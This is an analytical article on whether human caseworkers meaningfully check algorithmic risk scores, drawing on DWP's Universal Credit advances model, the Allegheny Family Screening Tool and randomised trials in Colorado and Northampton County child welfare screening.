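Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published figures by group, though for a different purpose. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. Since May 2022 a machine learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). If the score passes a threshold, the payment is paused while a caseworker reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve it. The department calls this human decision "the ultimate safeguard".

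The Dutch official knew that a file was high-risk but not why, while the British caseworker does not know even that a request is high-risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its assessment of whether the model is fair, explains that staff never see the score and do not learn that a model referred the case. The department also sends them a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. The caseworker therefore cannot check the flag or defer to it, but can use evidence to decide whether the request is genuine.

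How well this works depends partly on how many low-risk cases are in the mix, since staff who almost never see one will treat every referral as suspicious. DWP leaves the scale of the model's use out of its official transparency record, saying that publishing it could help fraudsters. The record lists "required training" as "N/A", perhaps because staff never see the tool's output.

For the year to March 2025, the fairness assessment compared how often the model flagged requests from different groups and how often caseworkers then declined the flagged requests. All the figures are ratios, so the 2.80 in the table means the model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44.

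| Group | Comparison group | Chance of a flag | Chance that staff declined a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (no significant difference) |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
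| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For the 55-to-65 group the model was flagging far more requests, and staff upheld a much smaller share of those flags. The department conceded that the model was not working as well as it would expect for some age groups, and said it would retrain it. (The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

The nationality figures are harder to interpret. A flag on a foreign national was about as likely to end in a refusal as a flag on a UK national, which suggests that the flags were equally accurate. But foreign nationals were flagged so much more often that those with genuine requests were more than twice as likely as their UK counterparts to have to find extra evidence. The median delay for a flagged request that staff approved was one day. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed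 the matter in August 2026 with *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It had seen classified details of the model and accepted that nationality was not a risk factor in it. Other inputs that correlate with nationality could still produce the disparity.

All of these comparisons assume the caseworker's decision is correct. If a caseworker wrongly refuses an honest claimant, the assessment counts the flag as correct. Review outcomes are also fed back into the algorithm, as the National Audit Office describes, so a mistaken refusal becomes an example of fraud that the next version learns from.

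### How often British staff reject a flag

The fairness assessment and the transparency record do not include the overall share of flags that staff reject. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, but neither rate can be worked out from that ratio alone. Staff could have declined 2.9% of flagged requests and 1% of the random sample, or 87% and 30%. DWP also told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that staff had declined about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. Calculating a rejection rate from that figure would require the number of flags.

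In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year and what proportion staff had upheld. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave neither number but said the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement is compatible with its use of the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review. The proportion upheld, if reported anywhere, would probably be in the assessment of the model's effectiveness that the department sent to the Public Accounts Committee in July 2026.

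Still, the ratios in the table imply that staff approved at least three-quarters of the flagged requests from couples. Staff declined these requests at 0.24 times the rate for single claimants, which cannot be above 100%, so the rate for couples cannot be above about 24%.

The same reasoning works for older claimants. Staff declined flagged requests from people aged 25 to 34 at 1.22 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, so the rate for the 35 to 44 group was at most 82% (1 ÷ 1.22). The rate for people aged 55 to 65 was 0.58 times the rate for that group, or less than 48%, so staff let through more than half of the oldest group's flagged requests. This makes the review more than a formality. British caseworkers overturn flags far more often than Polish clerks did, and hiding the score from them probably contributes, though nobody has published a comparison with staff who can see it.

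In November 2026 the department told MPs that it was testing another model on live cases. This one helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, and staff will again make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Researchers warned that it could disadvantage some claimants.

A Targeted Case Review is much more work than a check on an advance. An agent asks the claimant for documents, studies them and holds a telephone interview. A claimant who misses the two-week deadline for the documents may have their payments suspended. One man quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* said the demands had put him under serious "psychological strain". In 2024–25, when simple rules chose most of the cases, agents completed about one review a day each and found an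 error in 20% of the claims, so about four days' work in five went into confirming that a claim was correct.

The department's annual survey found errors in 24% of randomly chosen claims. That is higher than the rate in the targeted reviews, but the two rates aren't comparable, because the survey includes errors as small as 10p, while agents look for larger ones in the reviews. In its equality analysis, the department credits targeting with an improvement of about 12 percentage points. The department already picks some claims for review at random, so it could test the new model properly by comparing those claims with the ones the model picks, provided that agents review both to the same standard and don't know which is which.

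### When a low override rate is bad news

Let *p* again be the tool's accuracy, *k* the share of its correct outputs that workers accept, and *c* the catch rate. If workers correct every error they notice, then:

override rate = p×(1−k) + (1−p)×c

The first term counts correct outputs that the worker rejects, and the second counts wrong outputs that the worker catches.

In a hypothetical office, clerks override 0.5% of the computer's results. If the computer is right 99.5% of the time, the clerks may be correcting every error without introducing any. If it is right only 80% of the time, the same override rate means they catch at most 2.5% of its errors (0.005 ÷ 0.20), which makes the check nearly worthless.

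The catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the tool's error rate, so a low override rate is quite informative once there is even a rough estimate of how often the tool is wrong. At the Polish clerks' override rate of 0.5%, they could catch at most 50% of the errors if the profiling tool was wrong in 1% of cases, and at most 10% if it was wrong in 5%. Their check can therefore have been effective only if the tool was wrong in hardly more than 1% of cases.

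That is difficult to believe of a points system based on one interview, especially when 80% of job centres wanted it changed. But the job centres may have objected more to rationing help than to the tool's accuracy, and their opinion doesn't measure how accurate it was. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska considered whether the tool was statistically sound, and noted that restricted access to such algorithms makes their credibility hard to assess. Checking who later found work could not settle the matter either, because being in the third profile changed the help people got and therefore their chances of finding work.

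An agency could learn more by having clerks decide a random sample of cases without seeing the computer's result. Suppose they differ from the computer in 150 of 1,000 cases, while clerks who see the result change it in only five. The low override rate would then come from deference. The computer would not necessarily be wrong in all 150 cases, because clerks also disagree with each other. A second clerk should therefore decide the same cases without seeing either earlier decision. If the two clerks differ about as often as either differs from the computer, the cases may be hard to decide.

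To measure how often staff catch errors, the agency needs outputs that it knows are wrong. For a benefit calculation, it can plant errors in test cases and count how many the staff correct. For a profile or a risk score, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a panel of experienced caseworkers would have to agree on one first. The agency should also check whether staff were right when they overrode the tool, as researchers did for child protection recommendations in Allegheny County.

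DWP already has much of this for its advances model. Its caseworkers decide without seeing the score, and they review both high-risk and low-risk requests. Publishing the share they decline in each group would show how often they disagree with the model. It would not show how often the caseworkers are right, and the department has told the Public Accounts Committee that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. A second, independent review of a sample of refusals would at least show how many honest claimants the first caseworker had turned away.

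## Allegheny County: whether hotline screeners noticed wrong risk scores

Agencies rarely have risk scores they know are wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some. The county began giving its child protection hotline screeners risk scores in August 2016, and for about the first 17 months the fault displayed the wrong score for some families. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

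### How a report gets its score

State law requires Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate any allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse. For other reports, mostly allegations of neglect, a hotline screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. The county uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool only for these discretionary reports, which made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

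The tool uses county records on everyone named in the report, including parents and alleged perpetrators. These include records of earlier reports, courts, jail and public mental health services. Race is not an input. The first version had two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model scored each child from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. In November 2018 the county switched to a second version, which predicts only foster care.

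Screeners run the tool only after they have taken the call, looked up the family's history, assessed the danger and made a recommendation, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). They then pass everything, including the score, to the supervisor. The investigator who later visits the family does not get the score.

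The highest scores make investigation the default. In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more for any child gave the report a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the county investigated unless a supervisor overrode the label and documented the reasons. Later versions show a "High Risk Protocol" notice with no number, and only if at least one child is 16 or under. A low-risk notice now also recommends against investigating some reports, but staff can investigate them anyway without a supervisor's approval.

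Supervisors could override the "mandatory" label, and Cheng and colleagues found that they had screened out 21% of the children who received it. Whatever its other faults, this was a real check, unlike the nominal review in Poland.

### What screeners did with the wrong numbers

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) traces the fault to how the tool fetched a family's records. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The researchers later retrieved the records properly and reran the model to recover the correct scores. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The rest created a natural experiment on whether screeners noticed wrong scores, which would have been unethical to set up deliberately.

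The tool could show too low a score when it failed to find a family's records, for example a 12 instead of an 18. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been equal if screeners had simply followed the displayed score. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that band, so the extra visits seem to have been worthwhile.

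Reports that should have carried the mandatory label but lacked it suggest the same thing. Staff screened them in about as often as correctly labelled ones, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

Some reports carried the mandatory label by mistake because their scores were too high. Staff screened in 57% of these, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels, but they also rejected 34% of all labels, so only about nine of those 43 percentage points reflect any ability to tell a wrong label from a right one. A rejected label is also not always a caught error, because a family whose correct score is 17 may still need a visit.

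In a longer paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, point out that the fault did not occur at random, so underscored families may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the display. They therefore compared reports with the same *correct* score, and allowed for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener.

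The finding about low scores still held. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that staff would screen a report in were about 1.7 times those for a correctly displayed report. Once the county investigated, the odds that it offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. Apparently, those families were in more trouble than even the correct score indicated, and the screeners had noticed.

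The evidence about mistaken mandatory labels is weaker because only 41 reports had one. The label appeared to multiply the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, though this missed the paper's threshold for statistical significance, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues read this as a hint of automation bias. The label also made disagreement more work, since screeners needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a labelled report but not to screen in an unlabelled one.

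### Correcting the decision without finding the fault

Screeners could work around these errors because they had other sources of information. They had spoken to the caller, and they could open the county's record system, which still held the history that the tool had failed to fetch. Many had also done the job before the tool was introduced in August 2016, so they knew how to read a family's file without a risk score.

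It is less clear that screeners noticed the wrong scores. A screener who had already decided that a family needed a visit and then disregarded a score of 12 would produce the same statistics as one who realised the score was wrong. Having screeners make a recommendation before they see the score is one of the designs that Green thought promising, and it may explain much of the result. It can't fully explain it, because staff did not ignore the tool. After the tool was introduced, the share of reports they screened in rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score called for the mandatory label, while the overall share stayed at around 45%.

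De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault itself if the screen had listed the values used to calculate the score. A screener who read "earlier reports: 0" but found six in the file could have reported the mismatch to the county. The researchers also suggest that staff might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the file.

The study covers only wrong scores caused by bad records. It does not test whether screeners catch a wrong score when the family's records are correct.

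Screeners who joined the hotline after August 2016 have never done this job without the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is an open question whether they would do as well as screeners who have.

### What the tool would have done alone

The county has always said that the tool will not make decisions by itself. Cheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if it had, assuming that every child with a score of 15 or more would be screened in for investigation. The tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was 9 points.

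The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The new gaps, which supersede the earlier figures, were 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for screeners using it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool. On the new data, a cut-off of 15 would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children, while staff screened in about 47%, and some of the extra gap may come from investigating more families. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this by setting the hypothetical tool to screen in as many reports as staff did. The gap was then 15 points for the tool and 9 for staff, a smaller difference in the same direction.

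Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how screeners narrowed the gap. Staff seem to have narrowed it mostly because they distrusted high scores that came from a long history with public agencies. Black families in the United States have more of that history on average, so discounting it narrows the gap even when nobody is thinking about race. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, and the screener saw no point in investigating the home. In another the score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and untreated dental problems.

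Five screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One was handling the case of a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals, and believed the dentist had failed to report the family because it was white.

This doesn't prove that the overrides were correct, because a screener could narrow the gap by leaving Black children in danger. Cheng and colleagues tried to check by comparing decisions with what later happened to the children, and found the tool alone more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. On the new data, staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate.

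Better data may not settle whether screeners noticed wrong scores, because the measure counts an investigation as correct if the child later enters foster care or someone soon reports the family again, and the investigation affects both. Screeners also told the researchers that they were trying to find out whether the child was safe now, not to predict foster care. They asked callers, for example, whether there was food in the fridge.

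### The builders' comparison

Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the tool reduced racial disparities. Two of the colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool and disclose this in the paper. The group compares screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. They call a comparison between screeners and the tool alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the tool without screeners.

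Across 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019, the gap between reports involving Black children and those involving white children was 10.9 points before the tool was introduced and fell by 3.3 points afterwards. This finding contradicts the other studies much less than it seems to.

| Study | Gap before the tool | Gap with screeners using the tool | Gap if the tool decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
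| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues (better data) | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

*Gaps are in percentage points. The first two studies count children and the others count reports.*

Cheng's claim concerns the last two columns and Rittenhouse's the first two. Both can be true, because a tool can be more skewed than the people using it and still help them, for instance by pointing them to dangerous white households they used to pass over. The studies do disagree about how much the gap fell when the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues find a clear drop, while the two studies that use better-matched data over a shorter period find little or none.

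The county gave the tool to everyone at once, so something else that changed in 2016 could have narrowed the gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues respond that the gap narrowed most, by 6 points, among reports scoring 18 to 20, where the tool changes the default, and a rival explanation would have to account for that too. Their argument is reasonable, though the overall gap widened again in later years while the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Randomised trials of similar scores provide a cleaner test.

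The evidence on errors is mildly encouraging. Staff sometimes screened out a report and a child then entered foster care within six months. The share of reports with this outcome fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Among the highest-scoring reports, however, investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common. These investigations may have been needless, or they may have helped families enough to keep them together.

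So the default seems to account for much of the score's effect. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a score without a default may have different effects. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range.

### What screeners knew, and the pressure to agree

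A default changes decisions by making it harder to disagree with the tool, which is useful when the tool is right. Cheng and colleagues advise caution with the mandatory label because it could discourage the disagreements that narrowed the racial gap. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that organisational pressure and workers' beliefs about the tool's abilities compared with their own affected how much they relied on it.

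Some screeners' beliefs about the tool were out of date. One told Cheng and colleagues in 2021 that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, but the county had removed benefit records from the model in November 2018. The screener may still have been right in practice, because poor families appear more often in other public records, such as those of mental health services. But a worker who discounts scores for a reason that no longer applies will sometimes discount a score that is right. Staff also had little chance to learn from experience, because they didn't normally find out what happened to a family after they made their recommendation.

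### The tool in 2026

In October 2026, Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. The page says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model predicts removal from home, which is narrower.

Almost all of the evidence above concerns older versions of the tool. The wrong scores date from 2016 and 2017, and the newest study's data end in September 2019, two months after the county introduced the third version. That version was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote.

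The tool also features in a federal lawsuit brought by a disabled couple whose child the county removed. According to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, a judge has refused to dismiss the case. The couple's lawyers say a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." If so, either the score reached someone who was not supposed to have it or the caseworker guessed. The Pulitzer Center reported that the county does not tell families or their lawyers the scores, so the couple could not have checked. Even a parent who would immediately recognise a mistake in the records therefore never sees the score based on them.

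## Two randomised trials in which workers with a risk score did better

Allegheny County gave its risk score to every screener at once, so nobody can be sure what the same screeners would have done without it. Two other American counties showed workers a score for some children, chosen at random, and not for others. In both counties, children fared better on at least one measure when workers had the score. This comparison cannot show whether workers make better decisions than following the score alone would produce, so the researchers in Colorado had to estimate that by other means.

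### Colorado: a score the team could ignore

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers went through the reports that had arrived since their last meeting. Typically one member looked up the family's records while another took notes, and the team talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate. They investigated about 30% of reports.

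Like Allegheny's later versions, the score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The score depended mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which the team could look up for itself. It did not include the new allegation, which the team read aloud before anyone opened the tool. The workers therefore always knew something important that the score left out, and their training stressed this. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and a long history does not justify an investigation if the allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

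The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to have a score or not, and the household was meant to keep that assignment if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to use the tool. They recorded a score in 73% of the cases where they could see one, and some probably looked at scores without recording them.

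### Fewer injuries, with a wide margin of error

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children in the comparison group averaged 0.166 injury admissions after the report. Children whose teams could see a score averaged 0.034 fewer, a 21% reduction. The 90% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of about 39%. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), which misses the usual 5% threshold. The reduction is probably real, but it could be very small.

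A "harm index" gives slightly firmer evidence. It averages six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, substance exposure and avoidable trips to the emergency room. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six components fell, though none of the individual declines was significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills had registered the components before the trial but not the method for combining them, so the result could partly reflect a favourable choice of method. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results. The weakest result came from a plain count of separate visits (p = 0.10).

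The largest effect was among the children who came to the most harm. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, or roughly 20 fewer children. Based on that reduction, Grimon and Mills argue that the tool saved at least $1.25 million in public costs, compared with about $280,000 to build and run it for two years. They had not preplanned this test, so the savings are much less certain than the costs.

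The random assignment also had mistakes. The organisation that ran the tool overwrote some assignments early on, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. A later correction moved 80 children from the comparison group to the group with scores. If we assume that none of the children who switched had harmful hospital visits, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant. Under the opposite assumption, the fall nearly triples.

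### Different families, but not higher scores

The teams investigated about the same share of children with the score as without it. If the score made children safer, it must have done so by changing which families the teams chose.

Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children whom the teams screened out. Random assignment made the two groups equally at risk to begin with, and the county did little or nothing for most of the families it screened out. If screened-out children suffered less harm when the team had a score, the team must have been better at recognising which children were safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had a score, although this result too misses the 5% threshold. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, provide separate evidence. They found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the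 team had a score, and on 6% when it did not.

With or without the tool, the teams were about as likely to investigate a child with a score of 20 as a child with a low score. This makes sense because the law ties the decision to the current allegation, and many high-scoring children already had an open case. The county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, so another visit might have added little. The workers apparently made better decisions with the score even though they did not do what it seemed to recommend.

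### What the meeting notes reveal

The score summed up a scattered family history in a single number. Grimon and Mills think this let the teams spend less mental effort piecing that history together and more on what the caller had just reported.

Grimon and Mills looked for signs of this in the notes that teams took during their meetings. They first used software to sort the notes on about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tested whether the topics could be used to tell which teams had seen a score. The topics did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They then counted particular words. Mentions of siblings or custody appeared in about 63% of notes when the team had a score and 59% when it did not (p = 0.059). Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 69% of notes with a score and 65% without (p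 = 0.039).

These changes are small, and the increase in words about time is ambiguous. The list includes "current" and "now" but also "previous" and "history", so teams could have been talking more about the past. Meetings were about a minute shorter with the score, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no change. Teams may have spent less time searching records and used the time saved for better discussion, but nobody timed the searches.

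The pattern across cases is more persuasive. Grimon and Mills used three signs that a case was complex:

- the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear" (52% of children)
- the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes (27%)
- the child had made a hospital visit of a kind linked to maltreatment in the previous six months (16%)

By each measure, almost all of the reduction in harm was among the complex cases, and the effect on other cases was close to zero. We would expect this if the score reduced cognitive load, because a summary is most useful when there is a lot to keep in mind. It could also be because children in complex cases came to more harm in the first place, so there was more to prevent.

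Grimon and Mills also offer a simple mathematical model. The team cannot see a child's true risk, *r*. It sees a signal, *m*, which is the true risk plus some random noise. Its best estimate is a weighted average of the signal and the average risk of all children, *α*:

estimate = (1−γ)×α + γ×m

The weight *γ* is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of the variances of true risk and noise. Suppose the average risk is 10 and the signal for one child is 4. If the two variances are equal, *γ* is 1/2 and the team's estimate is 7. If the score halves the variance of the noise, *γ* rises to 2/3 and the estimate falls to 6, because the team now relies more on what it knows about this child and less on the average. The model assumes that the score reduces noise, so it explains how the score could have helped but is not evidence that it did.

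In 11% of the cases assigned a score, the team looked for it and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than the comparison group, so opening the tool was not enough to help. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted the team to think harder about the family's history.

### Disparities, and 170 Black children

Without the score, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving SNAP all had a higher harm index than other children. With the score, these gaps were 55% to 82% smaller. None of the reductions is statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 for girls to 0.55 for Black children. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills traced it to an error in how they had used their statistical software and withdrew it. They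 argue that the estimates still make it unlikely that the score widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, but they do not extend this argument to race.

The result on investigations of Black children is more striking, but it rests on only 170 children, 3.6% of those in the trial. When teams couldn't see the score, they were far more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child at similar risk. Grimon and Mills put the gap at 60 percentage points in their text and 43 in their regression table. It almost disappeared when teams could see the score.

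That change is statistically significant, but some of the groups being compared had as few as 23 children. It is not significant in the analysis that Grimon and Mills registered in advance, which uses the full range of scores instead of splitting them into high and low. It is also not significant when they add hospital records of race. Across all Black children, investigations fell by 13 points, which could also be chance. Grimon and Mills advise caution. Confirming that the score reduced unwarranted investigations would require a larger trial in a county with more Black families.

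### What the score would have done without the team

The county could not legally decide cases by the score alone, so no group in the trial tested this. Grimon and Mills estimated what the result would have been from the comparison group, whose scores they knew but the teams did not.

In an invented example of the method, the team investigates 30 of 100 children, and a score-only rule would also investigate 30, starting with the highest scores. Ten children are on both lists. The team and the rule therefore agree about 60 children, the 10 both would investigate and the 50 neither would, and hospital records show what happened to all of them. The other 40 require assumptions. Grimon and Mills assume that the 20 children whom only the team investigated would have been just as safe without a visit. For the 20 whom only the rule would have investigated, they try a range of values for how much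 a visit would have reduced harm.

Assuming that nobody is harmed when a visit is cancelled under the score-only rule favours that rule. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the rule for any benefit of a visit below one standard deviation. Most realistic values fall in that range, since children who went into foster care differed from the others by only about half a standard deviation on the index. But the workers' advantage is well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation in "efficiency and equity", but the evidence on efficiency is closer to a tie.

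The calculation also assumes that a visit helps every child equally, which is unlikely. The score was also a fairly weak benchmark, because it did not use the allegation. A model that included the allegation might have done better on its own. Grimon and Mills see the omission as a strength, because workers who know exactly what a score leaves out can judge when to depart from it. The trial is therefore nearly, but not quite, a counterexample to Green's argument.

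The estimate of who would have been investigated is more reliable, since it requires only ranking the children by score. The score-only rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score, and there was no sign that it would have reduced harm more. Similarly, in Allegheny County, the tool alone would have produced a wider racial gap than the screeners did.

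Grimon and Mills also considered a compromise like Allegheny's default, in which the county would have to investigate the children with the highest scores. Among children scoring 20 whom the teams screened out, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score, but only 0.1 above when it had one (p = 0.070 for the difference). Workers who could see the score were already finding most of the children a default would have caught.

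### Northampton County: more help for children with high scores

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the standard case records. According to Safe and Stable Futures, an advocacy group that supports such tools, the tool uses the county's existing child welfare data.

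When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and were more likely to enter foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. Subsequent reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny |
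| Children with the highest scores | No increase in investigations or services | More services and foster care placements |
| Repeat referrals | 5% fewer (not statistically significant) | Fewer |
| Racial disparities | Smaller gap in harm (not statistically significant) | No evidence of widening |

The difference in services is most likely due to when workers saw the score. In Colorado it was available only at the meeting about whether to investigate, and that decision depended largely on the allegation. The investigators who later recommended services or removal did not normally see it. In Northampton, a supervisor who saw a high score could look more closely at that case, which may have led to more services and placements.

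Colorado's teams seem to have combined the score with their own knowledge, since they did better without investigating more of the high scorers. But Northampton's supervisors did more for the children with high scores, and a fixed rule might have produced the same gain. Baron and colleagues conclude that algorithms can improve targeting "while preserving human discretion". This should encourage agencies that want to keep discretion, but it doesn't establish that the supervisors' discretion improved the decisions.

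### Objections to what the trials measured

The Colorado score predicts removal from home, which is the agency's own decision. If an agency has been too quick to remove children from poor families, a model trained on its records will predict more removals from poor families. Grimon and Mills reply that removal is one of the stronger signs of serious concern in an agency's data. They also found that the score predicted hospital visits in the comparison group, although the developers had no hospital records when they built it, so the score does contain information about harm. But the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families under a score-only rule suggest that it may also reflect the agency's habits.

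Predicting repeat reports would probably be worse. Allegheny County dropped its model of repeat reports because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

Hospital records are also an imperfect measure of harm, because much neglect never leads to a hospital visit and many injuries are accidents. An investigation might also change how a family uses hospitals, for instance by making parents afraid to bring a child in. Grimon and Mills started counting visits 30 days after the report, to exclude check-ups prompted by an investigation. They found no significant change in total hospital visits or in less urgent ones, which counts against the idea that families were staying away. Visits with an explicit diagnosis of maltreatment fell by 16%,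 but these were so rare that the fall is uninformative (p = 0.585).

Grimon and Mills chose hospital records as a measure before the trial began, arguing that they are objective, available for every child and independent of anyone's memory. Child protection records showed no clear benefit. Repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from education staff rose by 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills argue that repeat reports are an unreliable measure because they depend on who happens to be watching the child. If they are right, the same doubt applies to Northampton, where the fall in repeat reports is the main evidence that children were safer. The extra placements may also have directly caused some of that fall, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home the earlier report was about.

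### Federal support

In March 2026 the US government came out in favour of these tools. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) says that predictive risk models are more accurate and consistent than the manual checklists most American agencies use, and take much less work. It cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the models have "the potential" to improve child safety, save workers time and reduce disparities.

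The brief appeared four months before Baron and colleagues published their paper. The think tank FREOPP, which also favours the tools, notes that the Northampton findings had been presented at a roundtable the agency held but had not yet been published.

The two trials support the brief's claim about child safety better than its other claims. The Colorado trial found no significant saving in meeting time, though a trial in nearby Douglas County found a small one. Neither the Colorado nor the Northampton trial firmly establishes that a risk score reduces disparities.

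StateScoop reported in 2026 that only a handful of child welfare agencies had adopted predictive models. That number may soon grow, because in August the Administration for Children and Families awarded $6 million to pilot them in ten jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio, New Jersey and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026).

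## Screening teams that set the score aside

Grimon and Mills had to rely on the teams' notes to learn how a risk score affected discussions. Douglas County, also in Colorado, filmed some of its screening meetings for researchers. In the transcripts, teams opened the score as instructed, talked about it, and almost always kept the decision they had already made.

### Twelve minutes for each report

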